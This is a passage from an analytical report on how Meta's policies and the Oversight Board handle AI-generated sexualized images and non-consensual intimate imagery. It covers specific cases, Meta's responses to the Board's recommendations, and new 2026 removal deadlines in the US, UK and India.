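| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Assessing feasibility | Assessing feasibility; in progress | Not implemented; repeated | Still "derogatory" |
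| Replace "photoshop" | Implementing in full | Implementing fully; in progress | Not implemented; repeated | Replaced in the main English text |
| Treat AI manipulation as a signal of non-consent and waive the first NCII condition | Assessing feasibility | Implementing in part; complete | Reframed, not implemented | No such signal; the first condition now uses "and" |

By "reframed", the Board meant that Meta had made a related change instead of the one it recommended. That seems fair. The Board would consider the move complete only when Meta had removed the rule from one policy and added it to the other, and Meta did neither. For the AI signal, the Board required changes to both the public and internal guidelines. Meta clarified that AI-generated images can be NCII, but the Board found that the company still did not treat AI generation as evidence of non-consent.

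Meta's status labels can also overstate its openness to a recommendation. Meta listed the recommendation to replace "derogatory" as "assessing feasibility", but it had in effect declined it. In the same update, Meta repeated that it did not expect to make the change, as it had said since 2024.

### The Indian image under the current rules

The Indian image is a useful test of the two rules as they now stand. To remove it as NCII, a moderator would have to find that it met all three of the conditions in Meta's current policy:

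1. **Non-commercial and produced in a private setting:** doubtful. The Board did not mention any sale, but the probable source, a picture of the woman in beachwear, does not suggest a private setting, and it is unclear what setting an AI-generated image is "produced" in.
2. **Nude, nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose:** met. The text now says explicitly that AI-generated imagery counts.
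3. **A signal of non-consent:** not met on the known facts. Meta had no media reports about the image, and the Board described no vengeful caption, police record or report from the woman or her representative.

The NCII rule would therefore not remove the image, whatever the moderator decided about the private setting.

A moderator could apply the "derogatory" rule to the image without evidence that the woman objected. According to the Oversight Board, Meta applies this rule to content that combines a real person's face with a real or fictional body that is nude, nearly nude or in a sexually suggestive pose. The image fits that description, and the hashtags and account name indicated that it was AI-generated.

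This supports Meta's decision to keep a rule that works without proof of non-consent, but it does not show that the rule needs the word "derogatory" or must stay in Bullying and Harassment. If Meta adopted the Board's proposal to treat AI generation as a signal of non-consent, the hashtags would satisfy the third condition of the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the first condition would no longer apply. Meta could then also remove the image under the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy, possibly with a harsher penalty for the account.

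Like the existing rule, though, the proposed signal would not help with an image that Meta could not tell was fake.

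## Two later posts that tested the rule

Meta later made opposite mistakes with two posts. In August 2024, it removed a political joke about Kamala Harris and Tim Walz under the rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". About a year later, it left up a sexualized video of a private woman, although a user told the Oversight Board that the video was an AI-generated fake of a friend.

### The altered film poster

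A Facebook user replaced the actors' faces on the poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber* with those of Harris, then the vice president and a presidential candidate, and Walz, her running mate. The two figures were grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes, as in the original poster. The caption included a shrugging emoji and two middle fingers.

Meta removed the post, and the user appealed to the Board. Meta restored the post after the Board asked about it. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) says the company removed the post in error. Meta told the Board that pinching someone's nipple through clothing does not count as sexual activity. A moderator could easily get this wrong, because Meta treats squeezing a woman's breast as sexual activity in some images, including the American one from the July ruling.

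The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* described the poster as a "non-sexualized derogatory depiction of political figures". The rule covers only sexualized images, so Meta had enforced it too broadly. The Board was particularly concerned because the post mocked candidates during an election, and removing such jokes makes it harder for people to criticise politicians. It thought anyone would recognise the picture as ordinary satire.

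This was a summary decision, which the Board uses when Meta has already admitted a mistake. A panel approves these decisions without public comments, and they set no precedent. The Board did not say whether software or a moderator made the error, and one case cannot show how often Meta removes satire under this rule.

The Board also did not discuss whether its preferred word, "non-consensual", would have prevented the removal. It probably would not have, because the mistake was about the word "sexualized", which the Board had not asked Meta to change. Nothing suggests that Harris or Walz agreed to the picture, so it was non-consensual as well as derogatory, and a moderator who wrongly thought the pose was sexual would have removed it under either wording.

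Published examples would have been more useful. In an earlier case about protests in Russia, the Board had asked Meta to illustrate its Bullying and Harassment policy with examples of posts that do and don't break the rules. Meta declined after assessing whether this was feasible. A picture of two fully clothed politicians in a silly pose would make a good example of what to leave up.

The poster also gives Meta a better argument for keeping the rule out of its Adult Sexual Exploitation policy. That policy carries stricter penalties, so if it had included the rule, the same mistake could have led to a harsher penalty for the user than having a joke deleted.

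### The Instagram video

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman in a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The Oversight Board listed Colombia, Mexico and Peru as the countries concerned. Meta did not consider the woman a public figure.

The next day, Meta's automated system flagged the video as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. A few days later, two users reported it as pornography, and nobody reviewed those reports either. One of the users appealed to Meta, got no review, and then appealed to the Board.

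This user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the person who posted the video was still using her image to make sexualized content.

When the Board contacted Meta, the company's subject-matter experts looked at the video for the first time. They found no violation but restricted the video to adults. The Board announced the case in February 2026 and overturned Meta's decision on 23 June, about nine months after the video went up. Meta said it would remove the video within seven days.

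The Board called the video "reportedly" AI-generated because the evidence came from the friend. The person who posted the video had not disclosed any use of AI, and Meta had not labelled it. At the time, Meta did not detect the metadata that can identify AI-generated videos at scale. This uncertainty matters little under the rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also covers real footage.

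### Why Meta found no violation

Meta told the Board that none of its three policies required it to remove the video. The policies differ in how they define near nudity and how they treat consent.

| Policy | Nude or nearly nude, in Meta's view? | Signal of non-consent needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | No, but the video's focus on her body met the test for age-gating | No | Adults only |
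| Bullying and Harassment, "derogatory sexualized photoshop" | No, and her pose was not one that Meta defines as sexually suggestive | No | No violation |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation, NCII rule | Yes | Yes, and Meta found none | No violation |

All three policies count a picture as near nudity when private parts are partly visible behind something such as an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing. For NCII, Meta also counts lingerie and similar clothing, because people often share private pictures of this kind to abuse someone. It does not use this broader definition in its nudity policy because it would remove too many harmless pictures.

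Neither rule therefore applied to the video. The photoshop rule, which did not require a signal of non-consent, did not cover what the woman was wearing. The NCII rule did cover it, but only with such a signal.

Meta could narrow the gap by using the broader definition for the photoshop rule too. The concern about harmless pictures is weaker there, because the rule applies only to manipulated images that Meta already presumes are unwanted. The Board did not recommend this change, which would probably lead Meta to remove more satire, such as a politician's face on a figure in a nightdress. Moderators would still need to know that a video was fake.

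Meta said the video would have broken its Adult Sexual Exploitation policy if the woman had reported it, because her report would have been a clear signal of non-consent. Without one, Meta said it had no indication that she was "a real person". The Board objected to Meta drawing that conclusion merely because she had not reported the video. She had closed her account, which made it harder for her to find or report it.

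Meta accepted in its answer that this video could be NCII, so it seems to judge whether an AI-generated image was "produced in a private setting" by how the image looks. That would make the condition easier for some fakes to meet than its wording suggests.

The Board found that the video met all three NCII conditions, including lack of consent, because AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". The case for removing the video was strong, but this was a generous reading of Meta's rules. Meta's published list of signals included neither AI impersonation nor a report from a friend, and the Board recommended adding AI impersonation to it.

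### The review process and the rules

The Integrity Institute, whose members include current and former content moderation professionals, put most of the blame on the review process in its *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*. The Institute called the case a "pipeline failure" and said Meta mainly needed to get such reports to people who could evaluate them. It proposed a separate queue for reports of non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonation, with human review within hours. It also wanted Instagram to stop recommending a reported post and prevent users from resharing it until that review.

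The Institute said users had reported the video as a non-consensual AI impersonation. According to the Oversight Board, they had reported it "for pornography", and impersonation was alleged only in the user's appeal to the Board. If the Board's account is right, a queue for impersonation reports might never have received these two reports, and Meta would also have needed a form that let the user explain what was wrong.

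Faster review would not have been enough, because Meta's experts decided to leave the video up when they finally watched it. Even a report that clearly alleged impersonation might not have changed their minds, since Meta told the Board that it generally does not rely on third parties who say they are acting for the person shown. It makes exceptions for sources such as the police, the media and its trusted partners.

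The Board was therefore right that the rules had failed as well. The Institute also wanted rule changes, including more weight for reports from friends and a presumption of non-consent when someone alleges impersonation. In its comment, it criticised Meta for considering only its nudity policy, but the Board had not yet published Meta's explanation of all three policies.

### Age-gating as a remedy

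Meta said that age-gating the video kept it from younger users while respecting expression. That would be sensible for a suggestive video that an adult had posted of herself, but, as with the Indian image, it does little for a woman who never agreed to be shown.

This time the Board considered and rejected age-gating, because adults could still circulate the video and harm the woman's reputation or safety. It cited a comment from the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, which warned that age-gating can become "a de facto dismissal" of a complaint about consent. Witness commented that users can easily get around age checks, which is a weaker objection because even perfect checks would not have helped this woman.

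### The three new recommendations

The Board made three new recommendations:

1. Add a signal of non-consent to the NCII rule: context showing that an image is an AI-generated sexualized impersonation of a real person.
2. Let users designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that can report NCII on their behalf.
3. Add AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a separate category in the standard forms for reports and appeals, and make these forms available worldwide.

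The new signal is narrower than the one the Board proposed in 2024, which required only context showing that an image was AI-generated or manipulated. Under the new proposal, moderators would also need context, such as a caption or comment, suggesting that the image impersonates a real person. The Board still preferred its earlier proposal but presented this one as the least Meta should do.

The narrower signal could work against private individuals. The Board said that if a poster discloses the use of AI and nothing in the context suggests impersonation, Meta may conclude that the person is fictional. A moderator will usually recognise a film star but not somebody's neighbour. If someone posted a fake of a neighbour, labelled it as AI-generated and left out her name, the label would make Meta less likely to remove it.

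The signal would therefore work much better if friends could tell Meta who was in the picture. Meta says it treats public and private figures equally when looking for signals of non-consent, but private individuals have fewer ways to provide them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* noted that the police and media routes are mostly open to public figures. The Board concluded that everyone else's only effective route was to report the image themselves.

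Connected accounts would give them another route, but might not have helped in this case. The woman had closed her account, so she could have used the feature only if she had chosen someone beforehand. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider also accepting reports from any user who recognises a person without an account. That would have covered the friend who reported this video, but it would also make false reports easier.

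The third recommendation is the simplest. In June 2026 Meta had a special form with an option for deepfake intimate images, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta said it was extending the form to the rest of the United States. Users in the three Latin American countries linked to the video had to choose from more general categories.

### Meta's reply in September 2026

In its reply to the Oversight Board, dated 22 September 2026, Meta labelled all three recommendations "assessing feasibility". This label is misleading for the new signal, because Meta said in the same reply that it did not believe the signal was "operationally feasible" for the NCII policy and would continue to use its existing signals. It promised only to look for other ways to meet the spirit of the recommendation.

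Meta argued that AI-generated near nudity is not always non-consensual, since people may share such images of themselves. It said that removing them under its strict NCII rule would be disproportionate and that age-gating might be enough. This is a good objection to treating every AI-generated image as non-consensual, but the Board had asked for a signal of non-consent limited to impersonation, which would not cover a woman who posts an AI-generated picture of herself. A stronger argument for Meta would be that moderators often cannot tell who made a picture, though a better reporting form could help.

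On connected accounts, Meta said it was hard to verify at scale that someone was authorised to report for another person. The Board's proposal largely avoids this problem, because the user would name her representatives in her own account settings. The Integrity Institute pointed out that Meta already has a similar system, which lets users choose who will manage their accounts after they die. Verification is a bigger obstacle to accepting reports from people the user has not chosen.

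Meta also mentioned StopNCII.org, where adults can create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, so that participating platforms can find copies. This can spare victims from reporting every copy, but they must first know about the image and have it, so the tool would not have helped the woman in the video before she knew the video existed.

In response to the third recommendation, Meta said it would assess whether a separate category could make reports more accurate. It accepted that users may currently struggle to choose the right category.

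### Legal deadlines for removal

New laws put pressure on Meta to handle these reports faster. In the United States, the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms since 19 May 2026 to remove content within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty also covers known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), enforces it and has written to Meta and other large platforms.

Under the Act, either the person shown or an authorised representative can make the request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice and removal process requirement for platforms*. Meta therefore needs some way to deal with representatives in the United States, which weakens its case for not accepting them elsewhere. But the deadline starts with a valid request, so it does little for someone who does not know about an image. Even in the United States, the two reports of pornography would probably not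 have triggered the deadline, since neither user is known to have reported on the woman's behalf.

The UK has also passed a 48-hour rule, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explained that the deadline runs from an "intimate image content report" and that ministers can authorise "trusted flaggers" to make such reports. The Board wrote in June that the UK had "implemented" the 48-hour window, but Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, was still working out the details. Ofcom (2026) said in September that it would consult on updating its codes of practice to reflect the new law. Ferguson's *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (2026) reported that the consultation was under way by 25 November.

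India's deadline is much shorter. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had two hours to remove non-consensual intimate imagery, according to Aryan's *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*. The Board's June decision still gave the old limit of 24 hours. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* listed impersonation and "artificially morphed images" among the content subject to the two-hour limit, so a fake might qualify even if the woman in it is clothed. Two hours leaves Meta little time to check whether a complaint is genuine, so it will probably remove some pictures that people willingly posted of themselves.
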